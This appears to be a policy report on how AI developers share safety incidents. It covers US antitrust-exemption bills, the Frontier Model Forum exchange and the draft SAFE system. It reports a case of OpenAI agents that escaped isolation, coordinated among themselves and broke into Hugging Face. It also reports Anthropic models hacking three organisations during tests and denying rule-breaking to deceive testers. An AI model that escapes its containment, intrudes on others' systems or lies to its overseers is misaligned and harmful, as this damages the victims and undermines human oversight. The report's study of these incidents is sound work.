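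| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| Until 30 September 2026 | In force under a renewal that also applied retroactively to the lapses |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

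Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the February renewal changed only the expiry date, so the Act's protections stayed the same.

On 5 December 2026, the Act was in force with six days left. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that Section 1706 of the House of Representatives' annual defence bill would extend it through 2035. The House passed that bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as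 Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were working in early December on another stopgap that would fund the government into late March. The previous stopgap renewed the Act, so this one may too.

Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the Act's 2025 lapse appears to have had little effect on sharing. This is weak evidence that companies could do without the Act, because the lapse lasted only six weeks and many companies probably expected Congress to renew it. Industry associations argue that a longer lapse would do real damage. In July they wrote to House leaders that the administration regards the Act as essential to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair vulnerabilities.

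For AI developers, the Act's main limitation is that it covers only cybersecurity. The technical traces of the agents' attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify as threat indicators, but a finding that a model had deceived its testers or given useful advice on growing a pathogen probably would not.

### Three texts for AI developers

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress proposed three very similar texts to close this gap with an antitrust exemption modelled on the 2015 Act. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, drafted the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) for the House defence bill in June. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, filed amendment SA 6561 to the Senate defence bill, which appears in the Congressional Record for 13 July. Ten days later they introduced S.5105, the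 U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), as a separate bill.

All three texts define a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, with a significant impact;
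- substantially reduce the ability of its developer, an auditor or a government to monitor, contain or shut it down;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that risks one of these results;
- fall into the hands of a hostile state, such as China, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits such a state.

The definition covers potential harm, so it includes near misses. OpenAI could therefore have used the exemption to warn Anthropic and Google about its escaped agents, even though California's reporting law did not require it to report the breach.

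Companies would have to share the information in good faith and exclusively for security purposes, meaning that no more than an "insubstantial part" may serve another purpose. OpenAI could lose the exemption if its warning also explained how the incident would delay its next product. The recipient would also have to use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The exemption would therefore depend on a form of need-to-know access, and a developer that let its sales staff read a rival's incident report might no longer qualify.

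Each text makes the exemption an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must show that it more likely than not met these conditions. A company that shared information properly should eventually win, but it could spend years in court first.

The three texts contain a second exemption, for joint action to delay or limit the development or release of AI. Companies would have to notify the government in writing beforehand, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not need its approval. The texts list conduct that the sharing exemption does not permit (price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, and exchanges of price and cost information), but do not apply this list to the exemption for delays.

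| | Latta amendment | SA 6561 | S.5105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies may do to arrange a delay | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate strategies | The same | Coordinate or enter into agreements |
| Who must receive notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Attorney General | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| Risk that autonomous improvement must create | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" | "Substantial" |

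The Latta amendment gives companies less certainty than S.5105 because they lose the amendment's protection if the Attorney General or the FTC decides that they are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under S.5105, the Attorney General can obtain an injunction if the companies fail to prove their defence or if the Attorney General shows that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall.

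S.5105 protects companies from a much narrower range of claims than the 2015 Act does. It covers only antitrust claims, so customers could still sue over the shared information. It exempts the notices about delays from freedom-of-information requests, but not incident reports that a company gives to a government team.

None of the three texts had become law by early December 2026. The Senate ordered SA 6561 "to lie on the table", which keeps an amendment available for later debate, but had not begun debating the defence bill. S.5105 went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). It will expire with the current Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first.

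In September, a source told Bloomberg that the Schiff-Banks legislation had gone into the defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) also reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Neither report establishes that the final bill will contain an exemption.

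It is less clear whether the House included the Latta amendment in its defence bill. Latta joined Schiff and Banks in introducing the separate legislation on 23 July, the day after the House passed that bill. This suggests that the amendment was not in the bill, though he may have wanted a second way to get the measure passed.

### Sharing incidents and slowing down together

Much of the public argument about an antitrust exemption has concerned a coordinated slowdown in AI development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked on 12 September 2026 for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for this purpose, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*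 (Koenig, 2026).

Developers that tell each other how an agent escaped can go on competing as before, but if they agree to hold back new models for six months, customers have less to choose from and a developer that was about to overtake the others loses its chance. American courts have long been hostile to safety justifications for such agreements. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to dangerous work.

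Supporters of S.5105 mostly emphasise sharing. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argues that uncertainty about antitrust law can deter developers from working together on security risks. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that, with legal protection, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". Google and Health-ISAC also endorse the bill. But Schiff and Banks mainly stress China's theft of American technology, including distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

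OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. This shows that the largest developers are willing to talk under existing law, but they may not be sharing details of embarrassing incidents, and a smaller developer with fewer lawyers might not take the same risk.

Two former enforcers from the Biden administration also consider an exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, says existing laws already apply to dangerous AI products.

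The Trump administration has been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to cooperation on safety. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said the government wanted a strong AI industry but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He believes they want barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, has made a similar complaint.

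MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected both an exemption and any further collusion among the companies. He wants to make developers liable for harm caused by AI agents they designed recklessly.

These objections apply much more strongly to a joint slowdown than to warnings about incidents. Ferguson's fear of barriers to entry hardly applies to a technical report that any developer can receive, although it would apply to a sharing group that excluded newcomers. Kanter is probably right that companies can already exchange such reports lawfully. An exemption would still help with private lawsuits and cautious company lawyers, but only modestly, because the companies would have to prove their defence in court.

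A joint delay is far more likely than information sharing to need an exemption, and mistakenly exempting a delay would also do more harm. S.5105 contains both exemptions, so opposition to the one for joint delays could block the less controversial one for sharing. Congress could avoid this by passing the sharing exemption on its own.

Several of the companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord is voluntary and does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

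### What consent cannot stop

The consent rule binds the response team and its members, but courts, legislators and regulators can still obtain a report in several ways without the bank's consent.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can reach in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Courts, prosecutors, many regulators, committees of Congress | Copies held by the bank, the team or a rival |
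| Discovery | The opposing side in a lawsuit | Relevant documents, including internal emails about the report |
| Freedom-of-information request | Anyone | Records held by a public body, such as a national response team |
| Mandatory report | The authority named in the law | Whatever the law requires the bank to disclose |

AI developers face several of these legal risks at once. After the attack on Hugging Face, the FTC opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and produce documents. If a developer had told its rivals in confidence about an escaped agent, the FTC could ask any of those companies for the message.

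Congress may also compel disclosure. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be.

Mandatory reporting may expand too. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents to the federal government (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November to widen the reporting. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would instead create a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

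A response team can't promise to defy a subpoena, but it can promise to tell the bank about one promptly, where the law allows, so that the bank can ask a court to narrow the subpoena or keep the documents sealed. A private team avoids most freedom-of-information requests, which is one advantage an ISAC has over a national team.

The surest protection against compelled disclosure is to keep less identifying information. NASA can't hand over a pilot's name once it has returned the identification strip. The team could likewise delete the bank's name after a fixed period, but it has to set that period in advance and follow it routinely. Once it expects a lawsuit or an investigation, deleting relevant records may be unlawful.

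### How laws protect those who report

Some laws limit what others can do with a report after they obtain it. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. A company normally gives up this protection if it shows its lawyer's analysis to outsiders, but under the 2015 Act it keeps the privilege when it shares qualifying information with the federal government. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so even though the bank can keep its lawyer's memo about the break-in secret, its engineers may have to testify about when they noticed the intruder.

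European law is meant to keep reporting from worsening a company's legal position. Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying an authority does not increase the company's liability. A voluntary report creates no extra duties under either NIS2 or the rules for CERT-EU. The authority may still learn of a problem from the report, and NIS2 does not stop it from investigating.

A safe harbour goes further by promising a company lighter treatment if it reports as the rules require. A promise not to use the report as evidence is relatively weak, because an authority can build the same case from the company's own logs. A promise not to punish the incident is much stronger. The FAA makes both promises to pilots who report certain inadvertent violations to NASA. GovAI's proposal to trial safe harbours for AI developers would have to specify which promises it makes.

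### What the shields can hide

Victims have the strongest objection to these protections. Suppose the bank had ignored three warnings to update its file-transfer software before the intruder copied the payroll files. Its report to the response team might be the clearest account of that failure. If the law keeps the report out of court and away from journalists, the business customers may never learn that the bank was careless. Hawley raises a similar concern about AI companies. He thinks they should not be able to claim that their products are out of control and also avoid responsibility for the damage.

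The usual argument for the shield is that the bank would otherwise have stayed silent. This is a good argument if the shield covers only the report, because the customers can still demand the bank's server logs, its emails and the three warnings, just as they could if it had never contacted the team.

Legal protection for shared reports fails if a company can make existing evidence secret by attaching it to a report. An AI developer could send its entire internal investigation to a sharing group and later claim that the law protects every page. The law should therefore state that if a court could obtain a document before the company shared it, the court can still obtain it afterwards. The law should also preserve any duty to tell people that an intruder took their data, since they need to protect themselves whether or not they sue.

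A waiver of penalties is harder to defend, because it can excuse conduct that the authorities would have discovered anyway. It makes most sense for honest mistakes that the company reports quickly and repairs. A bank that ignored three warnings should not qualify, and neither should an AI developer that kept running unsafe tests after its agents had escaped once. Because of this exclusion, the companies with the most to hide will have the least reason to report, so the authorities will have to rely on mandatory reports, subpoenas and employees who are willing to speak.

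## Arrangements among AI developers today

Since March 2025, frontier AI developers have had a confidential channel for warning each other, run by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In August 2026, a coalition of mostly other technology companies drafted a more ambitious system. The US government and individual developers have started or proposed several smaller ones.

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven points, including enforcement and what happens after a report. Too few of the AI arrangements' rules are public for such a detailed comparison, but four questions are enough to tell the arrangements apart: who must consent, who receives the information, how serious an event must be to qualify, and whose identity could be revealed.

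### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six have signed the voluntary agreement, and only members take part. It covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (wording that gets around a model's safeguards) and tampered training data;
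- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of the attackers and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, hack into systems or act on its own.

Because the agreement is voluntary, a firm that discovers a jailbreak decides whether to tell the others. The Forum has not published a rule on what recipients may do with the information. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether Microsoft may pass a warning from OpenAI to a contractor or a regulator without asking OpenAI.

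The Frontier Model Forum explains that the exchange brings together the teams that work directly on technical defences. This resembles a need-to-know rule, but the Forum hasn't published who else inside a firm may read a report. It has been more open about how recipients may use the information, with a list of nine purposes:

- detecting threats;
- developing models safely;
- planning for incidents;
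- evaluating models;
- improving safeguards;
- researching safety;
- writing internal safety policies;
- monitoring for misuse and strange behaviour;
- finding weaknesses in the firm's own systems.

All nine concern safety or security, but safety and competitive advantage are hard to separate. For instance, firms may use shared information to generate artificial training data that closes a known safety gap. Suppose OpenAI sends Google a collection of jailbreaks and Google trains its model to resist them. Google's model becomes safer, but also easier to sell to a cautious bank. The agreement could hardly forbid this without making the information useless. It could more easily forbid Google from telling the bank that OpenAI's model had failed the same test, but the Forum hasn't said who checks that recipients keep to the list or what happens if one doesn't.

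Under the agreement, information qualifies for sharing by its subject, and the Forum has published no minimum level of seriousness. An escaped agent could count as a capability of concern, because that category includes acting autonomously, but a badly arranged test fits the agreement's subjects less easily. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's models hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. That mistake in the test arrangements may be what other developers most needed to hear about.

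The Forum describes the exchange as secure and confidential but has not published whether members learn which firm sent a report. Hiding the source would be difficult with only six members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 announced plans to pilot the information exchange with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers. By May the Forum was also exploring how to share information with governments. If the exchange grew from six firms to ten, each recipient would have nine possible sources instead of five. But if each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 5% to 9%.

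New participants would also have to trust a body that their largest competitors govern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each firm, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs. Nothing suggests that they read the incident reports, but a small developer might still prefer to disclose an embarrassing failure to somebody who doesn't work for a rival.

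### What the Forum reports having shared

Before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's misuse reports. This was useful, but it mostly gave members a closer look at material that was public or about to be.

In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, among other things. It had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

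All the evidence of the exchange's effect comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. The Forum hasn't published how many reports members sent, named a particular improvement or described a case in which a warning arrived in time to prevent harm. Its *Publications* page listed no later progress report in September 2026.

The claim is believable for jailbreaks, because a firm that reports one reveals a weakness its rivals probably share. It is harder to know whether members also report failures that affect only their own systems.

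Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been breached, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had done it, and Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own on 30 July. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but neither they nor the Forum appears to have said whether OpenAI used the channel to warn the other members.

### The exchange on distillation

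Members have been more willing to talk about distillation, the training of a model on a rival's outputs. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information on attempts, especially from China, to copy their models in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

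The three companies have a common interest in stopping distillation, but no such interest when one of their own agents escapes. All three lose customers when their models are copied, and a firm that reports an attempt reveals little beyond the fact that someone tried to copy its model. US officials estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The exchange on distillation therefore shows that rivals can cooperate against an outsider, but it is weak evidence that they would tell each other about their own mistakes.

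The people whose identities most need protection may be customers whom a developer suspects of copying, since they could lose access to three leading models at once over a false suspicion. The Forum has published no rule on what members may share about customers or how a customer could challenge a mistake.

The exchange also has a commercial purpose, which may explain why the Forum wants legal guidance. Its executive director told a House subcommittee in June that companies needed to know what security information they could share under antitrust and export-control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Meserole also argued that strengthening existing channels, one of which the Forum runs, would be faster and more effective than building new institutions.

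### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Two months later, another group proposed a new institution anyway. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with other technology companies on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI's admission. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August the Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and invited comments. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

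The Forum's members may share what they like, whereas SAFE's members would agree in advance to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of reportable incident:

- an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised.

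Members would also report certain near misses.

Under the draft, whether an incident is reportable depends on what the agent did, even if nobody died or lost a large sum of money. The breach of Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, would clearly qualify. So would Anthropic's three cases, even if those responsible thought the targets were part of a simulation, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

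Some cases would remain doubtful. The agents that left notes on the German wiki may not have needed special authorisation, since the site invites edits. Attempts to exploit flaws in the site would be easier to classify. The rule on continued probing also has a weakness. An operator who never looks at the logs never suspects anything, and so would have to report only if the agent got in or took something.

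In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says ordinary vulnerability reporting doesn't suit incidents in which an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, because there may be no faulty product to patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed.

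A report starts a series of deadlines, which combine the accounts of Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

| What the member must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the organisations affected | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first, confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, with exceptions |
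| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days |

Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, the tools it used, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. This could make SAFE's findings much more reliable than a company's own summary. For example, a developer might report that an agent "misunderstood" its instructions when the record shows that it read them correctly and then looked for a way around them.

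Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder and told Axios that SAFE follows the model of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The two comparisons fit together poorly, because NASA's system relies on voluntary reports and does not protect reports of accidents. Many of SAFE's reports would concern successful intrusions, which are closer to accidents.

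The preserved evidence also creates risks for the members. A credential in the evidence may open another organisation's systems, so its owner should cancel it before anyone stores it. A court can also order a company to hand over the record. SAFE offers no safe harbour, and its draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, according to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary. An industry group couldn't remove those rights anyway, because only legislation could give a company immunity from a regulator or a customer's lawsuit.

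Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But the views of developers whose agents have broken into other companies' systems are more relevant, and two of the best known such developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, don't belong to the Alliance.

### Who would read a report to SAFE

The exchange would receive confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend defences. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers". The announcement and press coverage do not specify whether observers would see individual reports or only the conclusions. A developer would want to know this before describing an incident that a regulator could investigate.

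The Linux Foundation's announcement promises independent governance, with no single company or part of the industry in control, but this would not by itself keep competitors' staff from seeing the reports. Cisco and CrowdStrike, which helped write the draft, sell security products, and FS-ISAC keeps such vendors off its member platforms. If SAFE's analysts come from member companies, SAFE will need a similar barrier or have to employ its own analysts.

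Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, makes a related objection in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He finds no equivalent in SAFE's design to NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports it reads. He would give international public institutions a part in defining incidents and distributing lessons, but no veto and no access to confidential reports. This would make the exchange more legitimate outside the United States, but it wouldn't settle who reads the confidential reports, which is what nervous developers care about most.

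Protection of the reporter's identity is also unfinished. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), the draft lists de-identification as a design principle that nobody has yet put into practice.

### Can a publication deadline coexist with consent?

The SAFE draft appears to require each member to publish its own preliminary report. The member accepts this duty when it joins, much as a client of a Japanese incident-response company can agree beforehand to the sharing of technical details. In that sense the member has consented to the requirement, though not to the release of a particular text. If SAFE instead published a company's report after 30 days whether or not the company agreed, that would plainly break a consent rule.

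An organisation affected by a SAFE member's incident may not have agreed to any disclosure. According to public descriptions of SAFE, members must notify affected organisations, but the descriptions mention no right for those organisations to approve what the member publishes. If Anthropic had been a member, it would have had to publish an account of its models' three intrusions, and a well-informed customer might have recognised one of the victims from it. Under a rule like CERT-EU's, each victim would have a say over whether its identity was revealed.

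A deadline also makes confidentiality less valuable to the reporter. In the repeated game described earlier, sharing lasted only while reporting did the reporter little harm. A report that must become public after four weeks does more harm than that, so a developer unsure whether an event qualifies would have a strong reason to decide that it doesn't. This matters a great deal for near misses, which often nobody else knows about, but less when an agent has entered somebody else's system, because the victim may reveal the incident anyway.

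The exceptions could weaken the deadline or make it meaningless. Axios reports that members would publish "when appropriate", and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the duty is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company with good legal advice can nearly always find a legal constraint to cite. Accascina argues that the organisation involved should be able to correct errors and point out specific dangers, but should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. He would keep reports confidential but publish their lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that expire.

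The best way to reconcile the two rules is probably to apply a fixed date to the technical lesson, which SAFE would write without names, and let the reporter and the victim each decide whether to be named. A developer whose agent entered another company's systems could still be required to publish an account under its own name, provided the victim first had a chance to remove details that identified the victim. After a near miss, the developer should be able to remain unnamed permanently.

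The date seems reasonable for a first account but too early for a full one. If OpenAI had been a member and the reporting period had started on 21 July, when it accepted responsibility for the breach, its confidential report would have been due on 27 July and its public one on 20 August. METR's findings about the agents' deception came out only in late August, so a preliminary report might have missed them. The draft's later update concerns repairs, so SAFE should also require members to correct their reports as they learn more.

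### Whether SAFE will start

In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. By early December, there was no public sign that the exchange had adopted final rules or begun taking reports.

The Alliance has grown quickly, to more than 100 members by October, when the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of other applicants, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Members include Microsoft and the French model developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Asked whether members would share information with rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, conceded that somebody would always question whether sharing was best for their company. He thought the Alliance's success would depend on the people taking part.

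Four of the Forum's six members are therefore outside the Alliance. The companies whose agents escaped belong to the Forum, and Hugging Face, a company those agents attacked, belongs to the Alliance. Microsoft belongs to both, but it could not freely pass a report from the Forum to SAFE because the Forum's agreement limits what recipients may do with shared information.

Even so, SAFE could be useful without the largest developers, because victims can report too. Hugging Face could have described the July attack to other members while it was still looking for the culprit, so that they could search their own logs for the same behaviour. But such a report may eventually expose a developer that never joined or agreed to the rules and has had no chance to give its side. SAFE would need to decide whether to contact that developer before circulating more than technical details.

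### Smaller and planned arrangements

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Organisations can submit incidents involving AI systems, and participating organisations receive the information in anonymised form. MITRE is closer to a classic trusted intermediary than either the Forum or SAFE, because it does not sell AI models. Lack of awareness may be an obstacle. Zhu and colleagues, who released FLARE-AI, found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report and that few people know of coordinators such as MITRE.

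The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to help federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies find and fix software flaws that advanced AI models discover. The Treasury leads it, with contributions from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. If a model discovered the flaw in the bank's file-transfer software, Gold Eagle would be a natural place to report it. A report about an escaped agent would fit only to the extent that the agent had exploited such a flaw, and the developer's poor supervision would probably fall outside the scheme. Lau and colleagues mention no rules on consent or on the reporter's identity.

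Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach. The bill would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents and a framework for testing frontier models before release. A developer would want to know whether the government could pass its report to an investigator or release it to a journalist, but the published summary does not cover this. Like S.5105, the bill will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it. The House's annual defence bill contains a separate programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers.

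OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a more direct arrangement in September. Mint, citing The Information, reported that a legally binding agreement would let each company test the other's commercial models for dangerous behaviour, provided neither kept the data. The two had tried a similar arrangement in 2025. In those tests, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

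Mutual testing doesn't depend on a company's willingness to disclose its own weaknesses, because a competitor looks for them. The competitor then has a list of those weaknesses, which explains the ban on keeping data. But a tester that has deleted its results can't easily check six months later whether the same weakness has returned. The deal would also cover only models already on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased internal prototype, which Anthropic would have had no right to test. Mint did not report whether either company could tell others what it found, and neither company appears to have announced a final agreement.

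Two wider initiatives have so far concentrated on standards. The White House accord of September, which six AI companies signed, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Either initiative could later add incident sharing, but public reports of their plans do not mention it.

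### The arrangements compared

"No rule reported" means that the public accounts discussed above contain no rule on the point.

| Arrangement | Who consents | Who receives | What is serious enough | Whose identity could come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (operating) | Each firm chooses what to share; no published rule on onward sharing | Six member firms | Three subjects; no published minimum | No published rule |
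| SAFE (draft) | Members accept reporting duties when they join; no rule reported for victims | SAFE and affected organisations, then the public | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing, some near misses | The member's, in its own public report; de-identification is only a principle |
| MITRE (launched 2024) | The organisation that submits | Participating organisations | Incidents involving AI systems | Participants receive anonymised data |
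| Gold Eagle (announced July 2026) | No rule reported | Federal agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies | Software flaws that AI models discover | No rule reported |
| Warner's bill (pending) | Reporting is voluntary; no rule reported on onward sharing | No rule reported | AI safety incidents; no threshold reported | No rule reported |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (talks reported) | Both, by contract | The other company | Any safety risk found in a commercial model | Each knows the other; no rule reported for outsiders |

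## Applying the rules to an AI safety incident

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of the rules on consent, need-to-know and thresholds. Both Hugging Face and the company whose AI agents caused the breach have published detailed accounts, so readers can trace who knew what and when.

### How the news travelled

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

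| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team inside OpenAI | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents and had reached the internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Agents in a cybersecurity test were scanning the research network |
| 6 July | JFrog, a software supplier | One of its products had a flaw |
| 16 July | The public, from Hugging Face | Autonomous agents had broken in, and nobody knew whose they were |
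| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | The public, from OpenAI | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 27 July | Three organisations and a testing company, from Anthropic | Anthropic's models had broken into the three organisations' systems |
| 30 July | The public, from Anthropic | The same |
| 5 August | The public, from OpenAI and Meta | OpenAI's trouble had begun in May, and a Meta model had also hacked a company |
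| 26 August | The public, from OpenAI and outside investigators | How the agents had worked together, and why |

OpenAI had signs of trouble three times before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw the messages and the internet access, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, told JFrog about the flaw and restarted its tests on 7 July.

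According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the agents' message board. Even a perfect sharing agreement would have passed on only what those leaders knew.

A response team that has only public information can do little more than repeat it. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face told the public what it could. It had informed the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, but it did not know which model the intruder had used. Thailand's response team, ThaiCERT, relayed this news five days later in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), on the same day that OpenAI admitted responsibility.

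Each company held part of the explanation, and they discovered the connection almost by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

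### When other developers could have learned something

Anthropic's response is the best evidence that a warning can help another organisation find its own incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

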